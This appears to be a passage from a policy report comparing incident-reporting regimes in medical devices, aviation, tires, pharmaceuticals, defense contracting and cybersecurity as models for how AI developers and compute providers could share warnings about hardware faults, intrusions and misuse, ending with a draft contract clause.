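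The FDA rule gives the hospital 10 work days to report after it learns of information that "reasonably suggests" a device may have caused or contributed to the harm. If the hospital doesn't know who made the device, it sends an injury report to the FDA instead. Hospitals don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, but importers must report malfunctions to the manufacturer within 30 days.

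This is the closest legal precedent for making an AI developer report to a chip maker, because for most injuries the hospital only has to report to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must investigate and make its own report to the FDA. Hospitals also send the FDA an annual summary, which it can compare with the manufacturers' reports.

The duty hasn't produced reliable reporting. The FDA inspected 17 hospitals after two scandals in which hard-to-clean scopes spread infections and surgical cutting tools spread undetected cancers. In 2016, a quarter of a century after reporting became compulsory, it said that some of the hospitals had failed to submit required reports and that staff were often unaware of the rules or untrained in them. The FDA said it didn't think these hospitals were unusual, but it had chosen hospitals with known problems, so the inspections can't be used to estimate a national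 rate of underreporting.

Fear of lawsuits could explain some of this underreporting, since a report may describe a nurse's mistake as well as a fault in the device. Congress anticipated this problem and generally barred the use of a hospital's report as evidence in a private lawsuit, unless the person who made it knew it was false. The FDA's account of untrained staff suggests that many hospitals fail to report simply because nobody there knows whose job it is.

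### Aviation: telling whoever could address the hazard

The 2024 US aviation rule imposes the broadest of these duties. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require aircraft manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing hazards before an accident. Congress also wanted pilots and airlines to be able to tell manufacturers when design assumptions turned out to be wrong. FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) carried this out and extended the requirement to charter airlines and air tour companies. Large airlines already had such systems.

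FAA's *Notification of hazards to interfacing persons* (2024) requires a company that identifies a hazard to notify any "interfacing person" that, to the best of its knowledge, could address the hazard or reduce the risk. An interfacing person is anyone who contributes to the safety of the company's products or services, such as a parts supplier, a repair shop or an airport. Passengers and competitors don't normally count.

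The FAA explains the rule with the case of an air ambulance company whose helicopter nearly flies into the ground. The company discovers that the volume of the terrain warning system fluctuates, so the crew can sometimes barely hear it. It examines the wiring, finds no damage and concludes that the system probably has a design or production defect. The helicopter's manufacturer says it didn't install the system, which a previous owner had added. The company tracks down the system's maker and sends it the report without the pilots' names and other confidential details.

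The company does not have to warn other helicopter operators that use the same system, because those operators do not contribute to the safety of its flights. It has to rely on the maker to warn them.

An early draft of the rule required companies to have a process for receiving warnings but did not require them to act on those warnings. The final version requires recipients to investigate, but only if they must have a safety management system, and the FAA left out firms that hold approval only for add-on equipment. The maker of the warning system in the FAA's example might therefore be free to ignore the report under this rule, although other FAA rules require manufacturers to report certain defects.

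Companies objected to much of this. GE Aerospace said that whoever finds a hazard may not know who is best able to fix it. The Cargo Airline Association worried that compulsory reporting would discourage voluntary reports. Others feared that their trade secrets would get out, since nothing would stop a recipient from publishing what it received. The FAA replied that a company normally needs to describe only the hazard, and that the two firms could sign a nondisclosure agreement. It added that a company that couldn't describe a hazard without revealing secrets was probably the one best placed to fix it.

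The FAA could offer little protection to warnings that companies send each other. When the rule came out, the agency could not fully protect the compulsory reports it received either, because the law that exempts voluntary reports from public records requests did not cover them. Congress extended that exemption to compulsory safety data within weeks, according to Global Aerospace's *FAA Expands Safety Management System (SMS) Regulations in 2024*.

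The FAA requires companies to keep records of these warnings for 24 months so that it can enforce the rule. Canada's aviation regulator said this might be too short to reveal long-term trends. Nobody seems to have published an audit of compliance, and it would be early for one because the FAA (2024) gave companies one to three years to set up their systems. Existing charter airlines and aircraft manufacturers have until May 2027.

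### What Ford and Firestone each knew

Firestone began making a tire for the new Ford Explorer in 1990. The tread on some of these tires peeled off at speed, which could make the driver lose control and the car roll over. In August 2000 Firestone recalled 14.4 million tires, about 6.5 million of them possibly still in use. *Firestone Tire Recall* (Rothberg, Bass and Thompson, 2001) states that by January 2001 the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), knew of reports of 148 deaths and more than 500 injuries.

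Firestone held the claims data, its records of demands for compensation over damaged property, injuries and deaths. By custom in the car industry, the tire maker gave the warranty on the tires and Ford gave the warranty on the rest of the Explorer, so customers took their complaints about tires to Firestone.

The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Firestone Tire Recall* (2003) contains testimony from September 2000 in which Firestone and Ford disagreed about Firestone's use of its claims data. John Lampe, an executive vice president of Firestone, admitted that "we never used claims data as an indicator of tire performance". Firestone had instead relied on tests, field surveys and the tires that customers returned under warranty, none of which had shown a problem. Jac Nasser, Ford's chief executive, disputed this, saying that Firestone executives had acknowledged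 the week before that the company had analyzed its claims and noticed a pattern as early as 1998.

Firestone's figures could be read in more than one way. Tread separations on one model rose by 194% between 1998 and 1999. Lampe pointed out that the increase meant little unless you knew how many more of the tires were on the road, because Firestone had introduced the model only in 1996 and was selling it in huge numbers.

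Dealers in the Middle East had reported tire failures to Ford since mid-1997, and Ford began replacing tires in Saudi Arabia in August 1999. According to Nasser, Ford repeatedly asked Firestone to test tires and to check for similar problems in the United States, and each time Firestone found no defect. Firestone took part in the Saudi studies and blamed desert conditions and drivers who let air out of their tires.

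The two companies disagree about whether Ford asked for the claims. Lampe said Ford had not asked before June or July 2000, while Nasser said Ford "virtually pried" them out of Firestone. Lampe's version is more believable because Nasser also regretted not asking "the right questions sooner". According to WardsAuto's *Ford's Nasser Upbeat Despite Firestone Fallout*, Ford did have Firestone's warranty data, but Nasser called it "meaningless" for this purpose because it mostly recorded minor damage.

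Firestone gave Ford the claims on July 28, 2000. Ford soon found that one model from Firestone's plant in Decatur, Illinois, had failed ten times as often as any other tire in the comparison. Firestone announced the recall on August 9. Lampe said that Ford had done most of the analysis. Ford could probably have found the pattern much earlier if it had received the claims each year, though the pattern was weaker then.

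NHTSA did not receive data on Ford's tire replacements abroad or on Firestone's claims, according to the House Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act* (2000). Between 1991 and 1999 it recorded only 46 reports about some 47 million tires. In July 1998 a researcher at the insurer State Farm found 20 cases of tread failure and emailed NHTSA, which thanked him but took no action until 2000, according to a teaching case from Auburn University. The House committee concluded that the agency had too little data and had also failed to use what it had.

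Fear of the regulator may have made matters worse. At the Senate hearing, Senator Richard Bryan described a Ford memo suggesting that Firestone had objected to the Saudi replacements because they might require notifying US officials. Firestone's head of quality denied that the company had warned Ford against the replacements. If the memo was accurate, a reporting duty made Firestone reluctant to act on a shared problem, which is the effect the Frontier Model Forum fears.

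### The TREAD Act sends the data to a regulator

Congress passed the TREAD Act within weeks of the hearings. The act requires vehicle and equipment makers to tell NHTSA about safety recalls abroad and to send it regular "early warning" data, but it does not require Firestone to send its claims to Ford.

Larger tire makers now report to NHTSA every three months. Under the agency's guidance, they list each claim involving a death or injury and give the number of property damage claims, warranty returns and tires made. The production figures address Lampe's objection because the agency can use them to calculate a failure rate. NHTSA keeps warranty figures confidential, but normally not claims for deaths, injuries and property damage. Ford can therefore find some of the information it lacked in 1999 in public data, several months late.

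The act raised the maximum fine for a related series of violations from $925,000 to $15 million and added prison terms of up to 15 years for people who mislead NHTSA about defects that have killed or seriously injured someone. They can avoid the criminal penalty by correcting the report within a reasonable time. The act calls this a safe harbor, but it protects only people who correct false or missing reports, not companies that share information with suppliers.

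Manufacturers have not always complied. In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million, in part for failing to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over eleven years. Later that year the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that NHTSA had not been checking whether manufacturers' early warning data were complete and accurate. In 2007 NHTSA stopped requiring some submissions because they had not helped it identify defects. No study seems to have established how many deaths the reporting system has prevented. This would be hard to measure because cars and tires have improved for many other reasons.

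Ford also obtained the data from its suppliers. Nasser asked tire makers for "more comprehensive data, faster", and Ford later said they were providing claims data from an early warning system that resulted from the TREAD Act. Having data on two brands was especially useful. There were 2 claims of tread separation for about 3 million Goodyear tires on Explorers, while a similar number of Explorers with Firestone tires had 1,183 separations.

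Instead of supplying more data, Bridgestone/Firestone (2001) wrote to Ford's chief executive, Jacques Nasser, in May 2001 to end a relationship of almost 100 years, saying that its foundation had been "seriously eroded". Each company was already blaming the other's product.

### How AI compares

| Case | Can the recipient repair the fault? | Is the event easy to define? | Does the reporter fear blame? | Could a regulator detect silence? |
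|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH | Partly; the supplier can correct its safety advice | Fairly, but "new" takes some judgment | Sometimes, if its own workers were hurt | Rarely |
| Medical devices | Often, if the device was at fault | A death is; its cause may not be | Yes, despite some legal protection | Sometimes, through inspections and manufacturers' reports |
| Aviation | Usually; the duty depends on it | No; almost any danger to a flight counts | Sometimes | Sometimes, through records and inspections |
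| TREAD Act | No, but the regulator can press for a recall | Yes, for counts of claims | Yes; a recall can cost hundreds of millions | Sometimes, through lawsuits and complaints |
| AI hardware and compiler faults | Usually | Not for silent errors | A little | Almost never |
| Misuse of AI models | No, but some suppliers can close accounts | No | Yes | Rarely |

The helicopter case closely resembles the compiler bug that Anthropic reported to Google's engineers. In both cases, one company noticed a failure that another could correct, and the report could leave out private details. A rule like the FAA's would easily have covered Anthropic's report. It might also have made Anthropic contact Google in December 2024, because the duty under the FAA's rule begins when a company identifies a hazard and continues even if that company has a workaround.

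The FAA's answer on trade secrets works less well for chips, because the FAA assumes that a company whose secrets are needed to describe a hazard can probably fix the hazard itself. Diagnosing a silent error can depend on the developer's model and training data, but only the chip maker can change how it designs or tests its chips. A law would have to specify how much work the developer must do to reduce that evidence to a small program it can share.

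REACH also requires suppliers to pass corrections on to their other customers, a duty that AI lacks. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave instead normally keeps the weaknesses OpenAI finds confidential. However, the REACH rule relies on every drum of a solvent being the same, whereas a defect may affect only a single chip, in which case warning other buyers wouldn't help them. The comparison works better for flaws in a chip's design or in a compiler, which other buyers would share.

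AI failures are also harder to define than injuries. A hospital usually knows when a patient has died, and it reports the death if a device "may have" contributed. Under that standard, a developer would have to report nearly every unexplained crash in a training run. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training, that would mean more than 400 reports in 54 days. Requiring an injury, as the hospital rule does, would eliminate almost all of these reports, including the useful ones, because a chip that spoils a training run doesn't injure anyone.

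Reporting counts, as the TREAD Act requires, may suit hardware better. A tire maker reports how many claims it received without having to decide what caused them. Developers could tell a chip maker how many parts they had removed and how many hours those parts had run, and the chip maker could compare these figures across customers. Nvidia's monitoring service already gathers some of this data.

A developer that reports a faulty chip has less to fear than Firestone did, because the fault is the supplier's and nobody has died. A break-in that OpenAI and CoreWeave could blame on each other would be much more like Firestone's case. The law that keeps hospitals' reports out of private lawsuits could be a model here, although it evidently hasn't been enough to make hospitals report.

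None of the four regulators is good at detecting when companies fail to report, and an AI regulator would do worse. NHTSA can compare a company's reports with crashes, lawsuits and drivers' complaints, and it still took eleven years to catch Honda's failure to report. No outsider could have known that a compiler was partly responsible for Claude's bad answers. The FAA's record-keeping requirement would be easy to copy and would give an auditor records to check. Those records would reveal warnings that a developer sent late, but not a fault that its engineers never wrote up.

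In the Ford–Firestone case, unlike in most of AI, the supplier (Firestone) had the data and its customer (Ford) needed it. Claude on Amazon Bedrock is similar, since Amazon holds the data and Anthropic could retrain the model. The tire case is therefore a better argument for requiring model hosts to tell developers what they learn than for requiring developers to report to their compute providers, which would send data in the opposite direction.

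### Deliberate misuse

These laws cover products that fail or that hurt people trying to use them properly. The hospital rule also covers mistakes, since a device can "contribute" to an injury when a nurse sets it incorrectly. But the laws largely do not cover deliberate harm. The fact that someone bought acid to throw at a neighbor, for example, is not new information about the acid's properties. The FAA lets companies add security to their safety management systems but does not oversee that part.

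The FAA's test would leave out some companies that could act against the six invoice fraudsters. It would require the developer to warn any company that contributes to the safety of its service and could reduce the risk. If the gang used Claude through Bedrock, that would include AWS, which could close the accounts. But if the gang dealt with Anthropic directly and rented the server for its fake invoicing site from another cloud company, Anthropic would not have to warn that company, because it contributes nothing to Anthropic's service, even though the company could take the site down within the hour.

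People who misuse a model can also switch accounts once they are caught, whereas a defective tire stays defective whatever its maker publishes. A warning about them therefore has to arrive fast, and preferably without their seeing it. Tire makers have 60 days after each quarter ends to file, so a claim from the first week of January may not reach NHTSA until the end of May. By then, nearly all of the fraudsters' internet addresses would be useless.

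Mistaken reports about customers also do more harm than mistaken reports about equipment. If a hospital wrongly suspects a pump, the manufacturer wastes some time examining it, but if a developer wrongly names a customer as a fraudster, a cloud company may shut down an honest business, which would then have good reason to sue the developer, the cloud company or both. A law requiring such warnings would need to give the customer a way to object, and none of the four regimes provides a model for that.

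Laws on the misuse of chemicals have sent reports to the authorities. Under the EU's 2019 regulation on ingredients for homemade explosives, a shop that notices a suspicious purchase must tell a national contact point within 24 hours. It doesn't have to tell the chemical's manufacturer, which could do nothing about the buyer. A similar law for AI would send reports of the invoice fraud to the authorities, and a cloud company renting the gang a server would learn of it only if the authorities chose to tell the company.

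## Contracts and protected reporting schemes in other industries

Drug companies and defense contractors report failures because their contracts require it, while pilots and corporate security teams use schemes that protect them when they report. AI developers and compute providers could copy parts of both approaches without waiting for a new law.

### Drug companies that sell a product together

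Two companies often sell the same drug, perhaps one in Europe and the other in the United States. If an American doctor tells the US company that a patient's liver has failed, the European company needs to know, because EU law gives it 15 days to report a serious suspected side effect, even one that occurred outside Europe. US law sets the same limit for serious side effects that the drug's label doesn't mention.

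The partners therefore sign a safety data exchange agreement. A typical one settles:

- which cases each partner must forward and how soon, often a day or two for a death and a few days for other serious cases
- which partner keeps the worldwide database of cases
- which partner reports to each regulator and answers its questions
- how often the partners compare their lists of cases, to catch any that got lost on the way
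- when each partner may audit the other

A case can be forwarded without proof that the drug caused the harm. European regulators require an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. The 15 days begin when the company's staff or contractors first have those facts, so a contractor who takes a week to forward a case leaves the company eight days to report it. In the United States, a distributor named on the label may send serious cases to the company that holds the drug's approval instead of to the FDA, but must do so within five days.

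Each company wants these clauses because it remains legally responsible for reporting cases even if it hires someone else to collect them. For drugs with EU-wide approval, fines can reach 5% of a company's EU sales. This liability gives partners a strong enough reason to exchange safety data even if they compete over other drugs.

The agreements are private, so there are no public figures on how often partners miss their deadlines, but even large companies have failed to handle reports properly. In 2012 British inspectors found that Roche had collected 80,000 reports through a US patient support program without assessing whether European regulators needed to see them. The reports included 15,161 reports of deaths, and nobody knew whether the drugs had caused any of the deaths.

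CoreWeave has no comparable reason to ask OpenAI for reports, since no regulator will fine it for failing to pass them on. If a law held compute providers responsible for certain incidents on their machines, they would probably start demanding reporting clauses themselves, and the law wouldn't need to dictate the wording.

### Defense contracts and the duty to report break-ins

The US Department of Defense, since renamed the Department of War, requires its contractors to report cyber incidents if their contracts involve sensitive but unclassified military information. Under the standard clause in these contracts, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), a contractor must report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The contractor must also keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days, hand over any malicious software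 it isolates, and give the department access for forensic work if asked.

The contractor must include the same clause, unchanged, in its contracts with subcontractors that handle the information, and those subcontractors must do the same with theirs. This is called a flow-down clause, although it applies up the supply chain, from the main contractor to its suppliers.

A contractor that stores the information with an outside cloud company must also make sure that company follows the reporting rules. In 2025 the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had broken the department's security rules. One claim was that it had used an outside email host without ensuring that the host met the requirements, including those on incident reporting.

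The reporting duty also applies to subcontractors. They report incidents directly to the department and give their customer only the report's number, according to *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, the department's instructions for using the clause. The customer learns that an incident happened but has to ask for the details. The clause lets the department release information to organizations that the incident may affect or that could help diagnose it, so a supplier could hear about a break-in, but only if officials decide to tell it.

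Defense contractors often report cyber incidents late. GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), a study by Congress's auditor, examined reports from 2015 through 2021, which Federal News Network put at more than 1,500. An estimated 51% arrived more than four days after the contractor discovered the incident, and 20% more than 20 days after, according to HSToday. In 55% of reports, the contractor did not know whether the attack had succeeded. Officials at the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, which receives the reports, said that much of the information isn't known within three days. The center's instructions, *Report a Cyber Incident*, call only for as much information as the contractor can obtain in that time.

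These figures cover only the incidents that contractors reported. They don't show how many firms kept quiet, which would be the more worrying number.

The department has kept the clause through two recent changes. This year's rewrite of the procurement rules left it intact, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. In July 2026 the department suspended the next phase of a program that certifies contractors' security, but a memo from the Department of War (2026) still requires baseline compliance under the clause.

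### A shared database of defective parts

The Federal Register's *Reporting of Nonconforming Items to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program* (2019) summarizes a related rule that requires federal contractors and subcontractors to report certain counterfeit or defective parts to a shared database, GIDEP, within 60 days. They must also check the database for reports on the parts they use.

When a customer returns a faulty chip to its manufacturer, other buyers may not hear about the fault. The Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP) is meant to let a firm that finds a bad batch of capacitors, for example, warn others that may have bought from it. GIDEP normally lets the supplier respond before a report goes out. Congress has also protected defense contractors from being sued for reporting counterfeit electronics, provided they made a reasonable effort to check whether the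 parts were counterfeit.

Firms reported few suspected counterfeits before reporting was compulsory. A Senate investigation published in 2012 identified about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the defense supply chain over two years, and the vast majority appeared to have gone unreported. GAO later counted 526 reports of suspected counterfeits in GIDEP for the five fiscal years through 2015. There seems to have been no comparable audit of reporting under the 2019 rule.

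The database would contain little about AI chips even if every contractor complied. Contractors cannot put the clause in subcontracts for commercial items, according to FindLaw's *Reporting Nonconforming Items*, and Nvidia's data center chips are ordinary commercial products. The rule may have changed, since the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* (2026) told the department's buyers to use revised quality rules from February 2026.

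### Pilots who report to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

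The FAA set up a reporting program the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the program for the FAA as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Anyone involved in a flight, including controllers and mechanics, can send NASA a report. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter to ask questions. They then remove the names from the report, and date-stamp and return the part of the form that identifies the reporter. The FAA may not use the report in an enforcement case unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

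If the FAA learns of a violation from a source other than the pilot's report, it can still record the violation. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend the license if the pilot broke the rule unintentionally, sent the report within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years. The stamped slip proves that the pilot reported on time. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence.

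NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received about two million in total. It can't order repairs, but it alerts those who can make them. For instance, if a report describes an airport sign that leads crews toward the wrong runway, NASA can alert the FAA and the airport, which can move the sign.

The reports are much better for finding problems than for measuring how common they are. NASA warns against using them to estimate rates, because reporting is voluntary and most of the reports are unverified. Pilots who have broken a rule also have an extra reason to report, so their mistakes probably take up more of the database than faults nobody would blame them for.

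Alerts and reports may also fail to prompt action in time. After the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, several American pilots used the system to complain about the aircraft, and one captain severely criticized the aircraft's manual. The FAA grounded the plane only after the second crash, more than four months later.

For AI, a neutral recipient for reports may be more useful than immunity from penalties, since a developer that finds a faulty chip has no penalty to fear. NASA's scheme also protects individuals, but an AI engineer who reports a mistake mainly has to worry about their employer.

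### Cybersecurity centers and the law that protects them

The information sharing centers that banks and energy companies run rely instead on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange signs of a cyberattack with each other and with the government. A company that follows the act's rules is protected from lawsuits and antitrust claims over the sharing, and the information is exempt from public records laws (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). In return, the company must remove personal details unrelated to the threat before sharing.

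A developer that warned its compute provider about an intruder could use this protection, since the act covers sharing between private companies. The act less clearly covers other misuse data, because it defines a threat as something that could harm the security of an information system and excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms. People who use Claude to write fake invoices, for example, are committing fraud but not necessarily attacking a computer. People who distill a model could argue that they only broke the terms of service.

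The Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not specifically address AI. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, believes the act's existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but that he would "absolutely" add distillation attacks to them.

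The act may expire before Congress updates it. It first expired on September 30, 2025. Congress restored it that autumn, let it lapse again at the end of January 2026 and revived it in early February (CNAS, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

In November, Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defense bill would renew the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, won't support a long renewal without restrictions on how officials deal with social media companies. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers.

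Legal protection alone has not persuaded many firms to contribute. The best figures come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free government service that passes cyber threat indicators between computers. Only 2 of its 188 participants shared any indicators with the government in 2017, and only 9 of 252 in 2018, according to *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The auditors also asked 17 participants about the quality of the indicators, and 11 complained that the indicators came with too little context to act on.

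A later audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), found that the number of indicators rose from about 1 million in 2023 to over 10 million in 2024, mainly because of one cybersecurity platform, which supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. The number of non-federal participants had fallen from 252 in 2020 to 87. Relying on one contributor had already proved fragile in 2022, when the total collapsed after a single federal contributor left.

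The audits may understate how much firms share, because the automated service doesn't record the warnings they exchange by email, at meetings and through their industry centers. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) concluded that sharing had improved overall in 2023 and 2024.

A participant in the government's service gets everyone else's indicators whether or not it contributes, so it can free ride. The Cyber Threat Alliance avoids this by requiring every member to submit a minimum amount of intelligence. Access to other firms' data can give a firm good reason to share its own, but apparently only if it would lose that access by sharing nothing.

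### A clause for a compute contract

A compute provider can't threaten a developer with a regulator's fine, and it is the seller, so it lacks the Pentagon's power as a buyer. It can still promise not to punish a developer for a warning, and it can offer warnings in return. A clause based on those two promises might read like this:

1. The developer will warn the provider if it has good reason to suspect that an intruder is using its machines to reach the provider's systems or other customers, or that the provider's hardware or software is producing wrong results. It will also warn the provider when it bans someone for organized fraud or another serious crime and has technical indicators that the provider could search for. It doesn't have to prove the cause first.
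2. The warning will state what the developer saw, when, on which machines or accounts, and how sure it is. It will include any technical indicators, and a small program that reproduces the fault if the developer already has one. It will leave out users' conversations, model weights, training data and the names of customers who are not under suspicion.
3. The developer will send the warning within 24 hours for an attack in progress, 72 hours for a banned user and ten working days for a fault. If the warning turns out to be wrong, the developer will withdraw it at once.
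4. The provider may use the warning only to protect its systems and customers, to look for the same people among its own customers, and to get the fault repaired. It may pass on what is necessary to the maker of a faulty part or to other customers at risk, without naming the developer.
5. The provider may not use the warning to set prices, allocate capacity, win customers, make investments, or design or train AI models. Staff who do that work may not see it.
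6. The warning is not an admission of fault. The provider will not sue the developer, suspend its service or end the contract because of it, but may isolate machines that are attacking others.
7. The provider will check the evidence before it closes anyone's account, and will give that customer a chance to object. Within 30 days it will tell the developer what it did. It will send the developer the same kinds of warnings.

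The first point follows the drug companies' practice of forwarding a case before anyone knows the cause. Otherwise a developer could delay its report for weeks while its engineers investigate. The ten working days for reporting a fault are a compromise, because a developer needs time to rule out its own code, but other customers may be using the same faulty part.

The limits on use resemble the Frontier Model Forum's, except that the Forum lets members use what they receive to generate synthetic data for fine-tuning if the aim is to close a known safety gap. That permission makes sense among developers, but in a compute contract it would give a provider that trains its own models a reason to show the warning to the people training them.

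In the invoice fraud case, the developer would ban the forty accounts and send the provider the ring's internet addresses and payment pattern within three days. A general-purpose cloud could then find, check and close the server behind the fake invoicing site. A provider with only a few large customers could drop that part of the clause.

The clause would do nothing if the ring rented its server from another company. The parties would also need to check that privacy law allowed the developer to send the addresses, because a contract between two companies can't waive anyone else's rights.

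### When the provider is also a rival

A provider that trains a competing model is the harder test of the clause. Suppose a developer runs its model on chips that the provider designed, and finds a compiler bug that appears only when it uses an unusual new method to speed up the model. The program that reproduces the bug would reveal something about the method. The clause bars the provider's model builders from seeing that program.

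But the compiler's engineers probably work with those model builders every day, because the company trains its own model on the same chips. The engineers can obey the clause and still remember what they saw in the developer's bug report. If the competing model used a similar method six months later, the developer could hardly prove that the idea came from the report rather than from a published paper.

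The developer's best protection is to send less, as Anthropic did when it gave Google only a minimal program. If even such a program would reveal the method, the two companies could ask an outside laboratory to run it and tell the provider only which part of the compiler fails. This would be slow and expensive, so suitable only for serious faults. For ordinary ones, the developer would probably work around the bug without reporting it.

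The ban on commercial use is easier to enforce for misuse data. The developer could add a few decoy addresses to a list of banned accounts and see whether any sales staff try to sell to them. The provider could also record who opens each warning and let an outside auditor inspect the record. It would also help if the two companies compared their lists of warnings, as drug partners do, although this would catch only warnings that got lost, not those the developer never sent.

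A contractual reporting scheme is weakest at preventing retaliation. SpaceX can end its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, so a promise not to cancel in response to a warning would be almost impossible to enforce. The contract could forbid the provider from giving notice for six months after any warning, but a developer that feared losing capacity could then extend its lease indefinitely by reporting a minor fault twice a year. Protecting only reports of break-ins that an outside investigator had confirmed would reduce this problem but leave most warnings unprotected.

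A neutral third party could receive warnings and hide who sent them, as NASA does for pilots. This might work well for Nvidia, which has many customers, but a provider with only two or three large tenants could usually guess which one had the problem. Anonymous reporting would also be useless whenever the provider had to know whose machines to isolate.

Some of these difficulties would matter less if a powerful customer insisted on the clause. The Pentagon buys services from frontier developers and already makes contractors pass reporting duties on to their suppliers. It could require developers to have a similar clause with every compute provider they use for defense work. A rival provider would still be tempted to use a warning to compete, but it would risk its own defense business if caught.
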